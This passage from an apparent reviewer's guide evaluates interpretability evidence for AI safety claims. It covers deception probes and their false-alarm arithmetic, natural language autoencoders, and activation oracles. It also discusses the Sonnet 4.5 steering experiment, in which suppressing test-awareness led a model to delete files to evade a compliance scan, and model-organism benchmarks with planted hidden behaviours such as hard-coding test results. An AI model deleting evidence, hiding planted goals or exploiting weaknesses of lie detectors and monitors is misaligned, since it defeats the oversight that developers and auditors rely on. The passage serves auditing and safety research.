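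NLAs can also miss thoughts that the model has written down. In a test that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. This was partly because the sample covered only 50 tokens of a long reply, but even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

This weakens one argument about the wrong tool result in the Opus 4.6 card, where the model reported 491 instead of 492. The NLA text mentioned deception at the misreported number but not before it, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. If NLA text can omit a suspicion the model has just written, the absence of deception from the text before the number is weak evidence that the model had no plan to deceive.

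### An outside test with false starting guesses

Anthropic released its training code, along with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) it had trained for several open models. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a demonstration and accepts NLAs that other people have trained. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, used the code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only Claude's guesses in the first stage.

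Adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess had no lasting effect. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, probably because it took up space that the verbalizer could use to describe the activation.

When the researchers told Claude to make false guesses, the results were more worrying:

| First-stage guesses | Variance explained | Claims true of the text |
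|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though nearly everything the second one wrote was false. The second may have done well partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly when it made everything else up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the guesses, which deals with the last token, reached 0.67. Even in the normal NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

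The test used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made many more true claims, even though it explained less of the variance (0.61). Given both comparisons, a developer can't use a high reconstruction score to show that an NLA's text is true.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?" The question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording changed their test scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

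A reviewer should ask for the exact questions put to the oracle and every answer, then have the developer rerun the questions in several wordings. The developer should also run the same questions on activations from unrelated transcripts as a null baseline. If the oracle's answers indicate deception in a harmless transcript, such as a cake recipe, they are not useful evidence of deception elsewhere.

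### A sampling procedure

The following procedure needs feature strengths on chosen passages but not the model's weights. The suggested sample sizes are based on the error margins they give.

1. Choose the features. If a claim relies on 20 features or fewer, relabel them all. If it relies on hundreds, relabel a random 60. Finding no wrong labels among 60 would mean that, with 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of the whole set are wrong. Finding six would put the share between about 4% and 21%.
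2. Hide the original labels. Mix the features with an equal number of others that are about as rare, so that the relabellers can't guess which ones matter to the claim. Use at least one person and one language model from a different developer.
3. Test the old and new labels on fresh passages, using detection. Comparing their wording isn't enough, because van der Ben and colleagues found that labels could stay similar while their scores changed substantially.
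4. Repeat the test with at least three random draws of passages, and with each label attached to the wrong feature as a null baseline.

Each feature needs four groups of passages:

| Passages per feature | What they measure |
|---|---|
| 100 that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths | Recall, to within about 10 percentage points |
| 50 random passages | Whether the label fits almost anything |
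| 50 near misses, such as fiction about lying or authorised file deletions for a deception feature | Whether the feature follows the concept or just its usual words |
| 50 that the reviewer writes or selects to fit the label | Precision, to within about 14 points |

The last group is necessary because an equal mix of active and inactive passages exaggerates precision. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits 80% of the active passages and 1% of the inactive ones. In a test with 100 of each, the label would fit 80 active passages and 1 inactive one, so its precision would be 80/81, or about 99%. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, it would fit 80 active ones and 999 inactive ones, so its precision would be about 7%.

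If a mundane label such as "commands that delete files" predicts a feature's activity as well as the developer's label, "strategic manipulation", the reviewer shouldn't accept the developer's label. If the reviewer does accept it, an auditor could cite a feature that is unrelated to the safety claim.

The reviewer should ask the developer for the following:

- For labels: the full wording, the model and prompt that produced it, the source of the text, the number of passages and draws, and the feature's strengths on the reviewer's passages.
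- For NLAs: the layer, the instructions for Claude's first-stage guesses, the grader's prompt, and every description from the sampled tokens, including those the developer didn't quote.
- For comparison: NLA descriptions from real sessions doing the same kind of task, mixed with the test transcripts so that the person grading them doesn't know which are which.

The reviewer can first count how many of the NLA descriptions' claims about the transcript are false. If a third of the checkable claims in a set are wrong, the reviewer has no reason to assume that the set's claims about hidden motives are more accurate.

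## Checking probe and steering results

A reviewer needs to know how a probe or steering result was produced to judge it, even though a number may look easier to check than a feature label or NLA text. If a developer reports that its deception probe caught 95% of lies, the reviewer needs to know what kind of lies the developer used. If a model misbehaved in 8% of tests when researchers suppressed a certain direction, the reviewer needs to know whether an equally strong push in some other direction would have had the same effect.

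### What to request for a probe

With stored activations and the details below, a reviewer can retrain a probe and test it on new cases without the model's weights.

- The training and test examples, with their labels and the rule for labelling them. If near-copies of a scenario appear in both sets, a good score may only show that the probe recognises the scenario.
- The layer, the tokens the probe reads, and the data the developer used to choose them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that their usual selection rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 for two earlier probes. They used layers 22 and 36 instead, which did best on a separate set of deceptive role-plays.
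- The alarm threshold, the data behind it, and whether the false-alarm rate counts tokens, responses or whole sessions.
- Scores on data unlike the training data, listed separately for each dataset, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
- The score of a language model that reads only the transcripts. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added little.

### Control tasks

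A linear probe on an activation with 8,192 numbers has 8,193 adjustable values. It can therefore perfectly fit almost any labelling of 2,000 training examples, even a random one, so its score on those examples is uninformative.

Test scores can also mislead, and a control task helps show by how much. The reviewer trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to deception. Suppose a dataset has 50 scenarios with 40 transcripts each. The reviewer tosses a coin for each scenario, gives all 40 transcripts the resulting label, and tests the probe on further transcripts from the same scenarios. The probe can succeed only by recognising scenarios. If it scores 90% on the coin-toss labels, a score of 95% on deception is weak evidence that the original probe detects deception, at least where some scenarios contain mostly lies and others mostly honest replies. Testing the original probe on scenarios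 left out of its training data avoids this problem.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can remove the probe's direction $w$ while the model runs:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the behaviour stays the same, the reviewer still can't rule out that the model uses the information, because the model may also encode it in other directions.

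### The best-known deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on true scientific statements with their endings cut off, some preceded by an instruction to be honest and the rest by an instruction to be dishonest. They then tested it on more realistic cases in which a model concealed something.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe as evidence that internal methods work. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, but that rate was measured on ordinary chat, which may not resemble the sessions a developer wants to monitor. Goldowsky-Dill and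 colleagues themselves considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

In *Did you lie?*, a later study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, not 1% of whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a reviewer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

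### Finding real lies to test on

A probe's score also depends on whether the "deceptive" test cases are really deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

One difficulty is telling whether a model is trying to deceive or just following a trained habit. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have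 planned this, or training might have given it a habit of harsher wording, so it's unclear whether a deception probe should flag it.

Many test sets also rely on role-play, where a model may just be following instructions to play a liar. In others, the prompt may change what the model believes, so that it sincerely says something false. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as reading the model's written reasoning or training models to deceive, and find them valuable but insufficient on their own. They suggest changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A reviewer can ask whether the developer did this for any of its test cases.

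Cooney and colleagues tried to get better examples by training 13 models to have hidden behaviours and using the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. One model believed its user was a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52, barely above chance, on the 13 trained models. A newer probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning and replies scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only examples where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

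Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest replies. Part of the failure therefore probably comes from a threshold that suited ordinary chat but not these models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

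### Probes that track obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for concepts other than lying that a lie detector might be picking up. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as ordinary assistants or as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

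Another test paired correct answers that broke a formatting instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
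| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.170 is much worse than guessing. The probe usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one, perhaps because disobedience and dishonesty went together in its training data. Another probe had the same problem even though it was trained on nearly 130,000 responses. It scored 0.901 with the same character prompt but 0.032 on the disobedience test.

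Developers could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid that question by defining a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The objection doesn't explain the arithmetic results, though, since those involve no character.

The new probe's perfect score on arithmetic is unsurprising, because its training data included cases where obeying an instruction meant giving a wrong answer. Its results on the characters are better evidence, but the probe may still depend on some other concept that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's tests for misleading concepts, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

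### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

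In a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A developer can therefore report an impressive test result and still face more than a hundred false alarms for every real one.

Catching more lies would hardly help, since only 0.99% of alarms would be real even if the probe caught every lie. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the reviewer would need to run the probe on about 31,500 honest responses without a false alarm.

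The probe would still be useful for screening. A flagged response is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one, so people or a slower automated check could review the 10,094 flagged responses instead of the full million. But the developer shouldn't present the number of alarms as the number of lies. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, an honest session of 100 responses has a 63% chance of at least one alarm if errors are independent.

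The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the probe catches most of the lies that matter. If it catches 95% of them, as these figures assume, a response that raises no alarm has about a one in 200,000 chance of being deceptive. But on Cooney and colleagues' trained models, balanced accuracy was 0.52. At that accuracy, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 5% of lies, and the absence of an alarm would reduce the odds of deception by just 4%.

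### The Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment

Anthropic's best-known steering result concerns evaluation awareness, which can completely undermine an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model referred so often to being tested.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness and see what the model did without it. Its researchers chose 14 directions:

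- Four were SAE features that had grown stronger during training: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were other SAE features, five of them related to fantasy, imagination, hypotheticals or living in a simulation, and one to tests from fate or God.
- Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario".

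They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength ad hoc, looking for the largest effect that didn't seriously damage the model's writing, and discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

The main test had 100 artificial situations that tempted the model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. They closely resembled situations that Anthropic had used in training. The table shows the results for this test and two others.

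| Test | Said it was being tested, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the main test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested significantly less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Suppressing the random features also reduced mentions of testing, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions.

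In one example, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct. Without steering, it refused to delete the files and didn't mention being tested. When the researchers suppressed a "testing" direction derived from one of the prompt pairs, the model deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the original refusal, but acknowledges that steering may instead have damaged the model's reasoning.

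Anthropic also ran 50 longer automated audits at a lower steering strength. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-scenario direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. It thought the mechanism might be harmless, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles. It also stressed that even the most effective steering didn't make Sonnet 4.5 worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial temptations.

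The comparison with Sonnet 4 is weak on that test. Nine misaligned actions in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4–16%, and 11 in 100 with about 6–19%. The comparison is much stronger on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

The random controls are evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen directions, but the highest figure alone is not. If the 14 chosen directions were no different from the ten random ones, a chosen direction would still have the largest effect 58% of the time. The number of directions with an effect is better evidence. If seven of the 14 caused misaligned actions and none of the ten random ones did, chance would produce that split only about 1% of the time.

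Anthropic gave all the SAE features the same length but did not do this for the four directions from prompt pairs. The random features used as controls are therefore a fair comparison for the ten SAE directions, but a less certain one for the other four.

Finally, Anthropic checked whether the four features that had grown during training predicted behaviour without steering. It sampled an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 temptations. Among transcripts that didn't mention a test, the features only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. Suppressing a feature can therefore change behaviour even when the feature explains little of the ordinary variation in that behaviour.

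### Tim Hua's critique

Within days of the card's release, *Tim Hua's Shortform* welcomed the experiment but questioned its strength and interpretation. Hua was working on a similar project at MATS, with models trained to act differently in tests and in real use.

Hua thought Anthropic could have suppressed the awareness more thoroughly by steering several layers at once, or by averaging the most effective directions. Both had worked well in Hua's own project. If Anthropic's steering left much of the awareness in place, 8–9% might understate how often the model would misbehave without that awareness.

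Hua also suspected that the "fake or suspicious content" feature might lead the model to refuse by making it distrust the user. Suppressing the feature would then make the model more compliant even if its beliefs about being tested stayed the same. This could happen even if the feature's direction doesn't overlap with the refusal direction, because a later layer can read the first and write the second. Anthropic had considered a simpler version of this problem, in which a direction mixes awareness with good behaviour, and thought it unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

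Random directions don't make a model less suspicious, so they can't show whether reduced suspicion caused the misaligned actions. A better control would be a direction for distrust unrelated to testing, such as one built from prompts about honest and dishonest customers. If suppressing it caused as many misaligned actions, Anthropic's explanation would lose much of its support.

The discussion under Hua's post has no identifiable reply from Anthropic, but Anthropic's next experiments are relevant to the critique. According to Hua, Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5 that November, using some prompts from Hua's project. Steering made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, but hardly changed its rate of misaligned actions. This may be because Anthropic had stopped training on artificial temptations like those in the test.

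Hua still wanted Anthropic to steer harder, until the model stopped mentioning tests at all. A reader objected that this might only stop the model from talking about tests, while its awareness of them continued to influence its behaviour. Hua thought steering would probably reduce both spoken and unspoken awareness, especially when the steering direction came from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests.

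### Separating a specific effect from general damage

A steering result is convincing when the chosen direction changes the behaviour at a strength that doesn't otherwise impair the model, and comparable directions don't change the behaviour. The reviewer should ask for results at several strengths, as in this invented example.

| Strength | Misaligned, chosen direction | Misaligned, average of 20 controls | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
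|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 8% | 0% | 88% |
| 4 | 14% | 11% | 52% |

The results at strengths 1 and 2 point to a specific effect. At strength 4, the controls cause nearly as much misbehaviour and the model fails at almost half of its ordinary work, so most of the 14% is probably damage. A developer that reported only this largest effect would be reporting its weakest evidence. The reviewer also needs the result for each control, because an average can hide a control that had as large an effect as the chosen direction. The probability that a single direction chosen in advance would beat all 20 controls by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With ten controls, it is 9%.

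The choice of controls matters as much as their number. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with any given direction the model uses. Steering with a random vector may therefore have little effect even when the vector is long, which makes it an easier control to beat than the random SAE features Anthropic used.

*SteerCheck* (2026) compares directions at a fixed "functional budget", which limits how much the steering may disturb the model. It also examines controls built like the real direction, but with the signs of the contrasting pairs randomly flipped. Such a control can retain part of the direction it is supposed to replace. In the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly the same pattern, flipping some of the signs and restoring the length gives either the original direction or its exact opposite. The reviewer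 should therefore ask for the cosine similarity between each control and the chosen direction.

The developer, Anthropic, can check capabilities as it did in an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, where it steered 29 features and found a range of strengths that barely affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But a steered model can answer such questions correctly and still make worse decisions in a long task, so the reviewer should also ask for success rates on harmless tasks of the same kind as the safety test. The developer should also report how many garbled transcripts it discarded for each direction and strength, because if it dropped 40 of 100, the remaining 60 may not be typical.

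When a steered model misbehaves fluently and competently, the steering direction may have supplied the misalignment rather than revealed something the model was hiding. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how steering directions derived from one narrow task made models misbehave broadly, with coherent and usable harmful answers.

A failed steering attempt also doesn't prove that the model lacks the targeted behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a known marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset, whereas steering its activations worked less well. Before reporting that steering didn't change behaviour, a developer should therefore show that the same method can switch off a test-dependent behaviour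 it knows the model has.

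## Testing the method on open-weight stand-in models

A reviewer who can't run a developer's method on the deployed model can run it on an open-weight stand-in. The reviewer then argues that the method's result on the deployed model deserves some trust, because the method gives correct answers on the stand-in and the two models are alike in the ways that matter to the method.

A reviewer could test the method behind Anthropic's feature monitoring of Mythos Preview by building the same pipeline for Llama 3.3, running it on a copy of Llama trained to deceive, and counting how many deceptive transcripts it flags. A good result would support the pipeline, but it would support the findings about Mythos Preview only as far as the two models are alike, and they differ in size, architecture, training and how long they reason before acting.

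The reviewer needs a stand-in with a known answer, so researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model by training it further. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Pando and AuditBench, two large sets of such models from 2026, show how well current tools find what researchers have hidden.

### Pando

If a model will describe its own hidden behaviour when asked, a tool that reads its internals may appear to work even if it adds nothing to what the model says. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance what each model would say about itself.

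They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a secret rule. Each case had ten labelled fields, such as price and colour, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation that cited only irrelevant fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

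Every auditing agent saw the same ten random cases with the model's answers, and most agents also got the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 then guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the agents predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent received | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
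|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Answers and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Answers and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise, the agents did best with gradients and relevance patching, which measure how much each field influences the decision. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens that would then be most likely.

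The unsuccessful tools' scores mostly reflected which field was being scored. For the logit lens, a field's identity explained 47% of the variation in its importance score, and whether the rule used the field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The same distinction matters in a safety report. In one of Pando's scenarios, the model judges whether a request violates policy, and the fields include the level of oversight. A tool can show that the model represents the level of oversight without showing that the model's decision depends on it.

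Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

$$0 \le \text{gain in best possible accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond the ten answers, the explanation and the case. If those already contain everything the tool can detect about the decision, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help.

The gains were modest even for the best tool. A simple program that used no model internals, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Having the form of the rule built in gave it an unfair advantage, but its scores show how much an auditor can learn from ten answers by reasoning about them well.

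SAEs and circuit tracing may have done poorly because they relied on Gemma Scope's dictionaries, which were trained before the rules were planted. A developer with a dictionary trained on the model under review might do better. The two successful tools need gradients, which stored activations don't provide.

### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

Pando's rules are simple and artificial. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests, flattery, and faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

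The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on each of 14 behaviours, using either transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

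An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with at most one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any internals. It uses a helper model to write many text openings, which the target model continues without the usual chat formatting.

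Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from transcripts, they made almost no difference. After the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on both kinds of model. A reviewer who had tested only the first group would have concluded that the tools work.

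Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model saw only a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

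They found that the agent failed for several reasons. It often ignored useful tools, and never used a basic version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had the evidence but missed its meaning. For the model that hard-coded test results, the SAE output included features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

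A developer who already knows about a cover-up and then finds a "concealment" feature is in the same position as the judge who knew the answer. A reviewer should ask for results from investigators who didn't know it. The gap also matters for Anthropic's recent system cards. In them, a Claude-based investigator reads the output of natural language autoencoders, and it could overlook a warning in that output. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, though, so a stronger investigator may miss less.

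In one of AuditBench's success stories, SAE features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 on a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The result may overstate how well the features work, because that model was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools. Two of the tools that read no internals succeeded in 15 runs.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent always gets ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often a method raises false alarms. A reviewer needs to know that rate before trusting a report that a method found something.

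### Planted behaviours can be too easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that planted behaviours can be easy to detect from a model's activations. They ran 33 models with planted behaviours, along with the original models, on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Steering with that difference made the models produce text resembling the data used to plant the behaviour. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even though it was allowed ten times as many questions.

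Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. A method that finds planted behaviours may therefore be detecting a side effect of narrow training that would be absent when a behaviour arises in normal training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters how a quirk is planted in a model. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training recipes, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained new models to pick up the quirks by imitating the first models' replies, a process called distillation.

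Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The most realistic training method, which worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training, also tended to give low scores. A success rate measured on models given a quirk by one method could therefore be several times too high for models given it by another, even when the two behave alike.

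Mixing unrelated text into the training data is not a reliable fix. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Changing the base model sometimes changed which recipes were easiest to detect. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation isn't mainly due to chance.

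### Planting can damage the model

A planted model may also be a poor stand-in because the training has harmed it. In *Your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment reports that many public planted models follow instructions less well than the originals and have less consistent preferences. Some also leak their training data. The team collected 18,584 replies from AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, and 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or company from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of those replies, 41% were unrelated to the prompt.

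Leaks make an audit unrealistically easy. A commenter on the post described ranking a model's outputs by how much more likely they were under the planted model than under a trusted one. An auditor using the top-ranked outputs found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases, a higher rate than with any tool tested in the original study.

Another commenter objected that most of the models assist users about as well as they did before their quirks were planted, and that the quirks are simply more prominent than they should be in an auditing test. On that reading, the models are still too easy to audit, but not broken. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without written reasoning and had based their main results on Llama.

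Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested whether damage to a model affects how well a tool appears to work. They retrained 80 of Pando's models with a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The original models had kept only 86% of the base model's score for chat quality, and the retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the planted rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. Some of the failures in Pando may therefore come from the models rather than the tools.

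The pattern wasn't consistent in a second set of models, which Wang and colleagues made by planting medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. A related tool uncovered more of a race bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of a gender bias in models with better chat quality. A reviewer therefore can't use a standard adjustment to correct a score for damage.

Models with a planted behaviour sometimes barely show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a planted model to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be correct.

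Behaviours that arose naturally would avoid these problems, and a few are available, such as the Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese in the middle of English replies. But researchers usually know about such behaviours because they saw them in the outputs. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes the same difficulty for planted models. Researchers build these models because they can't find natural examples by watching behaviour, but they need to observe the behaviour to confirm that a detector works. A detector can then succeed by picking up the behaviour itself, and it may fail on a model that hides its behaviour well.

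### Do features and probes carry over between models?

A direction found in one model has no meaning in another, but researchers can translate it. They run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map $M$ from one model's activations to the other's:

$$x_B \approx M x_A + b$$

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes and steering vectors between pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. The probes generally transferred well. Steering vectors meant to change the language of a reply worked almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others.

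Dictionaries did worse. When the team moved an SAE from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the translated features can cover at most that many dimensions of the larger model's space and miss anything represented outside them.

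In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then used them to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, the translated one would score between about 0.88 and 0.93. Translated steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

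These results support the idea that different models store some concepts in similar ways. But the concepts were common ones, and no one has shown that an intention to deceive transfers as well as positive sentiment does. Neither study tested whether the longer mechanisms in an attribution graph transfer. The maps also require activations from both models, so an outsider can't make one for a closed model without the developer's help.

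Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best direction for detecting a concept wasn't the best one for changing it. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the plain difference between averages when both disturbed the model equally. Validating a probe on a stand-in therefore doesn't validate a steering experiment that uses the same direction.

### Size and reasoning length

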